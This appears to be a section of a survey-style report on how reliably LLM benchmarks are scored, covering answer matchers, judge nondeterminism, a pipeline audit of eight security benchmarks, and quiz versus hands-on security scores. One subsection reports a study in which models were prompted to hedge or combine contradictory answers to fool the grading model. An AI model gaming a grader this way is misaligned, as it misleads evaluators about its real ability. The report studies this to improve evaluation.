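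But lists of reference answers are rarely complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested how well a model marked answers to factual questions when it could see the dataset's reference answers. Of 624 answers, the model wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

The proposed remedy, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it consults notes drawn from Wikipedia, which it retrieves using only the question so that a wrong answer cannot influence the search. On new questions, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 of a point with FactForm, compared with 0.20 with a matcher that gave only right-or-wrong marks. However, the average mark for incorrect answers rose from 0.03 to 0.07. Whether that is a good trade depends on the test, and Wikipedia would be little help with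 questions about a private malware log.

Converting CyberSOCEval to answer matching would take more than deleting its options. Of the 608 malware questions in the paper's counts, 372 have more than one correct option. A matcher would need to check a written answer against each item on a list, and someone would have to decide how to score true statements that aren't on the list. Some security tasks, such as writing a rule that detects an attack, can have many equally good answers. It would make more sense to test such a rule by running it on recorded data than by comparing its text with a reference answer.

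### Attempts to fool the matcher

A matcher might wrongly accept a response that is vague or gives several answers at once. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, using questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B to write long answers, to hedge between several answers when unsure, or to combine the most plausible option with a contradictory one.

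These tricks mostly lowered the scores. On GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9% of the questions when the matcher gave only 0 or 1. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the mark on 13% to 49% of the questions. Part of this difference arises because, with partial credit, a gain of even a tenth of a point counted as a success.

The choice of matcher mattered more than most of the tricks. Gemma-2-2B gave far higher marks than the other three matchers and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. A small matcher can work well, as the Qwen models did, but a test designer should check it against human marks first.

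Khatore and colleagues also used simple tricks, with the same fixed prompts for every question, and did not search for wording that a particular matcher would accept. A developer who trains a model to score well with one matcher might find such wording unintentionally. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

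### Does the same answer get the same mark?

A matcher is a language model, so unlike a program that compares letters, it can give different verdicts on the same answer. The clearest evidence comes from judges without reference answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on identical inputs with identical settings. They measured the agreement between each judge's runs using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

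The judges' self-agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when they decided whether a summary was faithful to an article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations.

These judges' output was partly random, so some variation was inevitable. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning the randomness off lowered accuracy, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, about as much as accuracy varied between ordinary runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points.

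### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable word, but the same question can still get different answers. A server usually processes many requests together, and how many it processes at once can change the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

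In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured the effect by running a small Qwen model on 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Restarting the program altered 25% of the written answers and 1.4% of the marks, although overall accuracy barely changed. With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, every answer was identical across restarts, and generation was about 4% slower.

This experiment tested the model taking the test, but a model that marks answers runs on the same kind of software. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges from Google and Anthropic ten times at temperature zero on a commercial cloud platform. They reversed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The main judge's overall winners stayed the same because its reversals largely averaged out, but two noisier judges often changed which models were in their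 top three or five. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero reduced reversals from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some models can't be run at temperature zero. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic marking of programming homework, required a temperature of at least 1. Over five runs, GPT-5 gave 13% of the 23 students the same total every time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

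Most of these markers did harder tasks than matching, such as comparing essays or awarding partial marks. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their right-or-wrong matcher marked about 1,000 short answers twice and changed its mark on roughly 1.8% of them. If changes in either direction are equally likely, they would typically move the overall score by less than half a point. That is small next to the 5- or 6-point gap needed to separate two models on CyberSOCEval, though some individual answers would still be marked differently.

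### Changing or losing the matcher

Different matchers usually agree on short answers. The three that marked the news questions, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all agreed on 94.7% of the answers and produced the same ranking. Chandak and colleagues found a few changes in rank among DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B, none statistically significant. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), other models agreed with the original marks on 89% to 94% of a 100-answer sample. At 89% agreement, scores could differ by several points if one marker is consistently stricter.

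A team may also have to change matchers if a company withdraws the old one. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. A downloadable matcher avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy. A team that also saves the tested models' answers, the prompt and the software can repeat the marking years later.

Security researchers have been cautious about free-form marking. SecBench, a security benchmark, includes short-answer questions marked by a model, but *RedSage* (2026), which presents a security model, reports results only for SecBench's English multiple-choice questions. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which tests systems that investigate security incidents, tried model-based matching, but human markers often disagreed with it. The team instead used a program that measures how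 many words two statements share in the same order and accepts a match above 42%. The program agreed with the human marks 91.3% of the time, although the team had picked the threshold to maximise that figure.

The marking program always gives the same answer the same mark, but it cannot recognise meaning. Suppose the reference is "The program added itself to the Run key". The statement "It created an autostart entry in the registry" shares only one of its eight words with the reference and fails. "The program removed itself from the Run key" shares six of its eight words in the same order, or 75%, and passes, although it says the opposite.

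## How repeatable the scores are: an audit of eight security benchmarks

Two teams that run the same multiple-choice test can get different scores, even if they grade it with a program that compares letters and always gives the same selection the same mark. Their evaluation pipelines may differ, and the model may choose different options from one run to the next. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security benchmarks and found that a single pipeline setting could change a model's score by more than 80 points. Other recent measurements suggest that scores on large multiple-choice tests usually move by less than 2 points when only the model's answers vary.

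The audit covers 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. About 85% of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and the rest require a written answer, usually a code in a fixed format. The eight benchmarks do not include CyberSOCEval.

| Benchmark | Questions | Format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU's computer-security questions | 100 | Multiple choice |
| CyberMetric | 500 | Multiple choice |
| SecBench | 661 | Multiple choice |
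| SecEval | 2,189 | Multiple choice, 927 with several correct options |
| SECURE | 2,502 | Multiple choice, 466 of them true-or-false |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 2,500 multiple choice, 2,110 written |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 3,000 multiple choice, 5,100 written |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | Multiple choice |

The ten models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose models that anyone can download (Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS), and four downloadable models trained for security work.

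### From question to score in five stages

Berriche and colleagues treat a score as the product of five stages:

1. The dataset supplies the questions and the answer key.
2. The prompt presents each question to the model, with instructions and sometimes examples.
3. The model generates a reply under settings such as the temperature, the maximum length and any signal that ends the reply early.
4. A program or a second model finds the answer in the reply and marks it.
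5. Another step combines the marks into a score.

As a formula, score = combine(mark(generate(model, prompt(questions)))). A change at any stage can alter the score even if the model and questions stay the same.

The team looked for nine pipeline settings in each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation matched the published program on only 28. The documentation left out 36, and for the other 8 the published materials were inconsistent. For example, CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1, but its program doesn't set a temperature. Anyone repeating these tests has to choose the missing settings, and two careful teams may choose differently.

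The team measured the effect of a setting in two ways. In re-scoring, they kept the model's stored replies and changed only how those replies were turned into a score, so any difference must come from that change. In re-generation, they changed the prompt or the generation settings and ran the model again. Only re-generation can test the stages before scoring, but the new replies may also differ by chance.

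### Multiple choice: replies with no answer in them

The largest score losses on multiple-choice tasks came from replies that contained no answer to mark. RedSage-Bench's program ended each reply at the first line break, which suits a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its replies were cut off before it had named an option, and it scored 0.0%. When the team removed this stop signal and gave the model room to finish, it scored 85.9%.

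SecEval limited replies to five tokens. The team ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The program saved the error messages as if they were replies and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of those letters happened to match the answer key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. GPT-OSS scored 0.4% under the original settings and 72.6% under the standardised ones. It reasons before it answers, so it probably used up the five tokens before reaching an answer.

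CyberMetric's prompt asked for the word "ANSWER" followed by "X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of the 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec, a small security model, wrote nothing on 490. Foundation-Sec's score rose from 1.0% to 85.2% after the team rewrote the instruction and standardised the other settings.

A score near zero is easy to notice, since random guessing on four options would earn 25%, but a smaller loss can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. On SecEval's 927 questions with several correct options, the eight models with readable replies gave only one letter 10% to 33% of the time, and exact-match scoring gave those answers no credit.

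Berriche and colleagues attribute the incomplete answers to a conflict between the general instruction to give "the correct answers" and questions worded as if they had only one. That may explain some cases, but not the one they print, where the question refers to "the controls" in the plural and Gemma-4 still named only one of the two correct options. Its reply, "D: Ensuring backend services", is about five tokens long, so the token limit may have cut it off before it could name another. *SATA-BENCH* found that models select too few options on other tests too, so some of these short answers may be genuine mistakes.

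### Multiple choice: finding the letter

RedSage-Bench's program scores each reply in several ways and doesn't specify which score counts. The strictest rule accepts only the correct letter on its own, while another accepts any reply that starts with it. The benchmark can also skip the written reply and use the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability. The last column of the table has the scores from the team's standardised pipeline.

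| Model | Reply is only the letter | Reply starts with the letter | Most probable letter | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | not available | 90.1% |

Primus-Merged, a small security model, usually gives the answer letter and then explains it. Its scores of 0.3% and 80.0% come from the same stored replies, so the difference is due entirely to the rule for reading answers from them.

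A model's scores from letter probabilities and from written replies differed by up to 40.9 points. The largest gap was for Gemma-4, whose written replies scored 45.7% when the program searched them for a letter. Its written score rose to 86.9% with a pipeline that suited it, so the gap is weak evidence of what Gemma-4 knows. Qwen3.6 scored much lower by probability, probably because that method reads off a letter before the model has done any reasoning. The two methods differed by less than 3 points for half of the eight models tested both ways.

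Molfese and colleagues compared letter probabilities with people's readings of the written answers. Agreement was 94.1 out of 100 when the prompt fixed the form of the answer, but only 74.7 when the model could reply freely. The most probable first letter therefore often differs from the answer the model goes on to give.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the eight small models in that study scored 1.7 points lower when the prompt prescribed an answer format than when it didn't. But when the prompt didn't prescribe a format, pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the replies that reasoned step by step.

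Molfese and colleagues also tested two small models trained to extract answers. These agreed with the human readers better than pattern matching did, but they rarely detected when a reply contradicted itself. The researchers made 1,000 replies that reasoned towards one option and then named another, which people would mark as having no valid answer. The better extractor flagged only 1.9% of them. When a reply committed to no option, the extractors sometimes chose one anyway, so the score of the model being marked partly reflected the extractor's own knowledge. On two benchmarks, 77% to 90% of the larger extractor's choices were correct, depending on the wording of the reply.

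The standardised pipeline in the security audit has a similar weakness in principle, since GPT-5.4 both finds the answer in each reply and compares it with the key. But people agreed with it on all 80 randomly chosen replies and on 94% of 120 chosen for being difficult, so it made too few errors to explain differences of 40 or 80 points.

### Tasks without options

Written answers fail in other ways. In one CTI-Bench task, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and has to supply the code that identifies the underlying weakness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*, a page of sample questions, includes one about a cross-site scripting flaw in the website software Maccms, for which the answer is CWE-79.

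Only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies to this task contained a readable code, and both were correct. CTI-Bench's program ignores unreadable replies, so it reported a score of 100.0%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure describes the model well, because Gemma-4 scored 70.9% in the standardised pipeline.

Leaving out unreadable replies can also distort scores on multiple-choice tasks. On a SECURE task about software weaknesses, the security model Primus-Nemotron scored 100.0% when unreadable replies were left out and 9.4% when they counted as wrong. Leaving them out can occasionally give the better estimate. On CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 scored 66.1% with unreadable replies left out and 24.7% with them counted as wrong, and its standardised score was 65.6%. But this works only if the readable replies are representative of the rest, so a benchmark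 should report how many replies were unreadable.

Three other problems affected only the written tasks:

- Some tasks ask for a vulnerability's severity as a string of eight ratings. One program looks for it on the last line of the reply and another anywhere in the reply. They disagreed on 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found an answer.
- In a task about identifying attackers, CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group. This raised Llama 3.3's score from 44% to 70% on the same 50 answers.
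- AthenaBench reads only the last line when it asks for a list of attack techniques. Scores changed by up to 40 points, though typically by 7, depending on whether the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Multiple choice avoids these problems because an option letter has no synonyms and no near misses.

### One pipeline for every model

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks with the same settings wherever the tasks allowed. The average score rose by 33 points on CyberMetric and 32 on SecEval, but by only about 1 on CTI-Bench. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

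The team compared the old and new rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was −0.47 for MMLU's computer-security questions, 0.03 for SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 for the other six benchmarks.

On the MMLU questions, Primus-Nemotron ranked first in the original pipeline with 87%, and Gemma-4 ranked eighth with 59%. In the standardised pipeline, Gemma-4 tied for first with 90%, and Primus-Nemotron tied for eighth with 76%. A company that picked the top security model from the original ranking would have chosen one of the weaker ones.

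With only 100 questions, several of these places in the ranking depend on chance. When the team repeatedly drew new samples from the questions, the correlation was between −0.71 and −0.25 in 95% of the samples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, the original scores came from written replies, while MMLU's official method uses the probability the model gives each answer letter. The eight downloadable models were also scored that way, and their ranking still correlates negatively with the standardised one, at about −0.6.

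The standardised ranking is probably the better guide to what the models know, because it doesn't mark a model down for an unexpected answer format. None of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether models follow a format. But a security team whose software accepts only a bare letter or code might care a great deal about that, and for them some of the original failures would be real.

On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the prompt and generation settings reordered the models more than changing how answers were read from the replies. For those five, a team could not fix the ranking just by re-reading the stored replies.

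### Do 23 tasks measure one ability?

Berriche and colleagues also examined how much each task adds to what the others measure. They applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences in a table, to every model's score on every task. One component accounted for 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so adding more tasks provides little new information.

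Differences in difficulty between tasks may be a simpler explanation for the figure. In the calculation as described, each row of the table is a task, each column is a model, and the columns are put on a common scale. This does not remove the differences in difficulty, which are large. No model scored above 8.3% on CTI-Bench's attack-technique questions, while every model scored at least 68% on every part of RedSage-Bench in the standardised pipeline. Such differences could produce one dominant component even if the tasks ranked the models in quite different orders.

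The models do rank differently on different tasks. RedSage-Qwen3, a security model, came first on CTI-Bench's weakness codes and ninth on SECURE's true-or-false questions. To find out whether the tasks measure a single ability, the team would need to put each task on a common scale instead of each model. Without that, the 95.25% is weak evidence of a single ability.

### When the same model answers again

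The audit didn't repeat its tests with identical settings, so it can't show how much a model's own randomness affects its scores. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) did repeat theirs, in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 each answer 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects, five times with each of three prompts. The questions were true-or-false, single-answer and multiple-answer, and the team marked them by exact match.

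At default settings, each model's best and worst runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the ranking never changed. Some mistakes were just as stable, so more runs would not have exposed them. For example, all three models accepted the statement that the product owner is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders, which the answer key marks as false, following the official Scrum guide.

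*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic language models, describes three runs on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least stable benchmarks tended to be small, with 100 or 180 questions, while several large ones varied by 0.2 points or less.

Scores vary less from run to run on larger tests. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right on a 600-question test, and its other answers stay the same. The number it gets right will typically vary by √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or 0.8 percentage points. On a 100-question test with the same share of uncertain questions, the variation is about 2 points. Many individual answers change on both tests, but most of the changes cancel out. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency in small models' individual answers to standard multiple-choice questions, which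 is compatible with a steady average.

Scores can vary more on longer tasks. In *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, the noisiest models' best and worst scores across three attempts differed by an average of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% over five attempts at each task, but would have scored 80.9% if only its best attempts had counted. Average scores can still be steady when individual results change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models five times each on operating particle-physics software. Of the 280 model-task pairs, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once, but the models' average scores typically varied by only about 1.3 points.

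### What more runs can and cannot fix

A steady score can still owe something to the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

Averaging K runs divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and give the same answers on every run. Their scores are perfectly repeatable, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

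For a single model's score, the choice of questions often matters more than repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that on 99 programming problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for a typical model. Repeated runs help more when a team compares two models question by question, as Miller recommends, because Wang found that most of the variation in such comparisons usually comes from the models' answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models this way and averaging many runs reduced the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

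On a multiple-choice test, averaging repeated runs can also remove some of the luck of guessing, if the model guesses anew on each run. At temperature zero it mostly repeats its guesses, so the score varies less between runs but is no more accurate.

### Limits of the audit

The 80-point failures are extreme cases. Where the team could calculate a typical effect, it was sometimes much smaller, such as 1.3 points for the choice of reading rule. Standardisation barely changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CyberMetric and RedSage-Bench. On multiple-choice tests, the models most at risk of a wrong score are those that reply in a form the pipeline wasn't designed to handle.

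The auditors wrote parts of some of the "original" pipelines themselves. SecBench's developers published no evaluation prompt, generation settings or marking program, so the changes in its ranking partly reflect differences between two sets of choices the auditors made. Four of the standardised choices also have reasonable alternatives, including how to treat unreadable replies and whether to give partial credit.

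GPT-5.4 graded the replies and was also one of the models tested. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the other nine models' replies on nearly all the tasks, and it agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

A standard pipeline also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. The team flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" answer. It used an automated process to check 998 of them against authoritative sources and found that the key was wrong on 238. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The keyed answer is 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. Because the team checked only suspicious questions, these figures don't give an error rate for whole benchmarks.

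Finally, the audit tests the benchmarks' reliability, not their validity. The team estimates that more than 95% of the questions in RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, SecBench and the MMLU set test recall of facts. A perfect pipeline would make those scores repeatable, but they still would not measure how well a model investigates an attack.

### What a benchmark has to publish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request by the US standards agency for comments on draft guidance in 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI tests as only beginning to emerge. Berriche and colleagues propose a record for each task, because tasks within one benchmark often have different pipelines. Together with the details of each run, it would include:

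- the exact questions, the source of the answer key and the date of any reference that changes over time
- the full prompt, including general instructions and examples
- the temperature, length limit, stop signals and other generation settings
- the exact model version and the date of the run
- the program that reads the answers, or the judge model with its prompt and settings
- the scoring rule, the treatment of unreadable replies and the method of averaging
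- the share of unreadable replies and any known weaknesses of the pipeline
- the model's raw replies

The list should also include the number of runs and how much the scores varied between them. The raw replies are especially useful when someone finds a marking error after publication, because anyone can then correct the scores, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.

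## Whether security quiz scores predict hands-on performance: DFIR-Metric and CAIBench

Two security benchmarks from 2025, DFIR-Metric and CAIBench, have scores for some models on both quiz questions and hands-on work with files, logs and tools, so we can compare the two. On both benchmarks, models do far worse on the hands-on tasks than on the questions. On DFIR-Metric, though, the models with better quiz scores mostly do better on the hands-on tasks too. CAIBench has only four models with both kinds of score, too few to tell whether quiz scores predict hands-on performance.

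### DFIR-Metric: a quiz, puzzles and disk searches

DFIR-Metric covers digital forensics and incident response, the work of recovering evidence from computers and reconstructing attacks.

The DFIR-Metric quiz has 700 four-option questions based on certification exams, official guidelines and research articles. One asks which command lists the modules loaded on a Linux system (the answer is lsmod). Each model answered every question three times, with the correct option in a random position. The team reports the average accuracy and the share of questions a model got right all three times. Random guessing would score 25% on the first measure and 1.6% on the second. Mistral-3B, the smallest model tested, scored 56% and 26%, both far above those levels, although the team describes it as barely better than chance.

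The puzzles imitate capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players solve a security problem to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The team wrote 50 templates and generated three versions of each by changing details such as keys and log lines. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a skipped puzzle scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Every model finished below zero, so skipping every puzzle would have earned a higher score than any of them got.

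DFIR-Metric adapts its disk-search tasks from tests that NIST designed for forensic software. The paper describes this part as disk and memory forensics, but the tasks it explains all search disk images, which are complete copies of a disk's contents. The model has to write a Python program that finds the files, including deleted ones, that contain certain text. Only 7 of 4,590 attempts by nine models succeeded. The benchmark therefore gives partial credit for four steps: finding the right file system, image, search text and file type.

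| Model | Quiz average | Puzzles solved, of 150 | Disk searches, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 46 (31%) | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 47 (31%) | 38.5% |
| Grok 3 | 91.9% | 40 (27%) | 21.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.6% | 18 (12%) | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.4% | 38 (25%) | 25.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 89.8% | 35 (23%) | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89.3% | 43 (29%) | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 86.5% | 33 (22%) | 15.4% |
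| GPT-4o mini | 85.8% | 27 (18%) | 12.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 84.7% | 22 (15%) | not tested |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.4% | 24 (16%) | not tested |
| Gemma 2 | 79.9% | 0 (0%) | not tested |
| Mistral-3B | 55.9% | 22 (15%) | not tested |

### The quiz mostly ranks the models correctly

Spearman's correlation, the previous section's measure of agreement between rankings, has a simple formula. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models, then

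ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

For the quiz and the puzzles, the squared differences add up to 96.5 over 13 models, so ρ = 1 − 579/2,184 = 0.73. For the quiz and the disk searches, ρ is 0.75, but over only nine models. Both correlations are fairly high, but the first has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, because it covers only 13 models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings. It came fourth on the quiz and twelfth on the puzzles, which contributes 64 of the 96.5 total for squared rank differences. Without it, ρ would be 0.93. Excluding a result after seeing it isn't a fair test, but formatting errors may explain Claude's low rank on the puzzles. The team found that models sometimes worked out the right answer but failed to return it in the requested format, though it doesn't say which models did this. On the disk searches, Claude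 wrote five of the seven programs that worked.

The correlation is compatible with the large gap between quiz and practical scores. If three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on a quiz and 20%, 25% and 30% on practical tasks, both tests rank them in the same order. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on the quiz and only 31% on the puzzles, but was among the top two models on both. The lower puzzle score shows that 93% is not the share of forensic work GPT-4.1 can do, but it isn't evidence that the quiz ranked the model wrongly.

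The quiz's predictions suffer more when models score near the maximum, because their scores are then too close together to separate them well. The top seven models are less than 4 points apart on the quiz, and by the first section's formula, two models must differ by about 3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet the same seven solved between 12% and 31% of the puzzles, and among them ρ is only 0.5.

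Nor does a high correlation show that security knowledge is what helps. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a mathematics test might have ranked these 13 just as well. (The single dominant component that Berriche and colleagues found across security tasks would point the same way, if it were better evidence.)

### CAIBench: contests, simulated networks and four comparable models

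Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined existing tests with new ones in five categories:

- Knowledge questions come from SecEval, CyberMetric and CTI-Bench.
- Separate CTF challenges include an easier set called Base, the harder Cybench and a set on hacking robots.
- Cyber ranges are simulated systems and networks, which the model usually has to break into and take over.
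- In attack-and-defence contests, two teams get identical vulnerable services and 20 minutes to attack the other side's while keeping their own running.
- A privacy test asks the model to find and mask personal data in 78 texts.

The models did the hands-on tasks in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. They worked through an agent, a program that lets a model run commands and read the results. The agent for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks had one tool, and the agent for the cyber ranges was set up for attacking. In the contests between models, each team had one agent to attack and one to defend.

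The table averages the three multiple-choice tests. Adding CTI-Bench's task on weakness codes would not change the order.

| Model | Multiple-choice average | Base | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 80% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 78% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 45% | 10% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 75% | 46% | 50% |
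| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 54% | 18% | – |

Only four models have both quiz and CTF scores. The rank correlation with the quiz average is 0.95 for Base and 0.4 for Cybench. For the cyber ranges it is −1, which means the ranking is completely reversed, but that figure is based on only three models. A random ranking of three models would be completely reversed one time in six. The best CTF model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has no quiz score.

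Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about attacks doesn't imply being able to carry them out. They emphasize how much lower models score on hands-on tests than on quizzes, such as alias1's 31% on Cybench and 89% on CyberMetric. The comparison between alias1 and the older alias0 is better evidence. Alias1 scored slightly lower on the quizzes but solved twice as many Cybench challenges, so a buyer who looked only at quiz scores would have missed the improvement. However, the difference is about six challenges out of 35, which could be due to chance. The team works at Alias Robotics, which makes both models.

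In the contest, GPT-5 beat alias1 on four of ten machines, lost on two and tied on four, although alias1 did at least as well on every knowledge test. GPT-5's 40% win rate is weaker evidence of a gap between quiz scores and hands-on performance than it seems, because a win rate depends on the opponent. Two flawless teams would tie every match and each have a win rate of zero, so a win rate can't be compared with a quiz score as if both measured the share of work done correctly.

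### Missing skill

Some of the gap between quiz scores and hands-on performance appears when models answer questions without options, even before they use any tools. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,996 multiple-choice questions from published solutions to CTF challenges, then asked the same questions without options. GPT-4 Turbo marked the free-form answers and accepted only those that would work without changes.

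| Test-taker | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Five students, on a sample | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo scored less than a point apart with answer options and 15 points apart without them, so most of the difference between them did not show up in the multiple-choice version. Without options, the students' scores also fell by about half, even though they all had CTF experience. A large drop is therefore not evidence that a test-taker lacks real knowledge.

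### Weak tools

Ji and colleagues also read records of earlier attempts at CTF challenges. Many models failed because they could not install a missing Python library or repair a faulty script. In one challenge, the model correctly worked out that it had to split a large number into its prime factors. It then tried slow methods until time ran out, although it could have looked the number up in an online database.

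The team built an agent with interactive tools and searchable notes on attack techniques, which raised the number of challenges solved from 39 to 73 out of 100. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised it by another 11. The notes supply knowledge as well as convenience, so the first gain can't be attributed to the tools alone. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports the counts of 39 and 73 as 19.5% and 36.5%, apparently because it divided them by 200. This makes the gap between knowledge and practice look much wider than it was.

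DFIR-Metric gave its models even less help. They could not run code on the puzzles, one of which asks for a flag hidden in scrambled data. A short script could unscramble it in a fraction of a second by applying the same operation to every byte. In the disk searches, 48% of the models' programs failed because of errors in the code and another 10% ran out of time. An analyst would read the error message and try again, but the published procedure mentions no second attempt. The scores probably understate what the models could do with ordinary tools.

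Set-up can affect scores even when every model has an agent. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% on Cybench, while CAIBench reports 46%, though the two figures may cover slightly different challenges. More generally, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, a 2026 review, reports that giving a model an agent raises its CTF scores more than moving to the next generation of models does.

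### A harder scoring rule

DFIR-Metric scores both its quiz and its puzzles in two ways, so we can check whether the gap between them depends on the scoring method. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.8% on the quiz and 31.3% on the puzzles, a gap of about 61 points. If we count only the quiz questions and puzzle templates it got right all three times, the scores are 89.3% and 28%, and the gap is still about 61 points. Correcting for guessing lowers the quiz score by only 2 or 3 points.

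All-or-nothing marking lowers scores more when a task has many steps, just as exact match lowers them more when a question has many options. The survey describes a test that splits a simulated attack into six stages. The average score per stage was 0.41, but fully autonomous systems completed less than 6% of the attacks.

Partial credit makes such failures easier to interpret. Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDFBench 1.0*, score the same kind of disk search by F1, which combines precision and recall:

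F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

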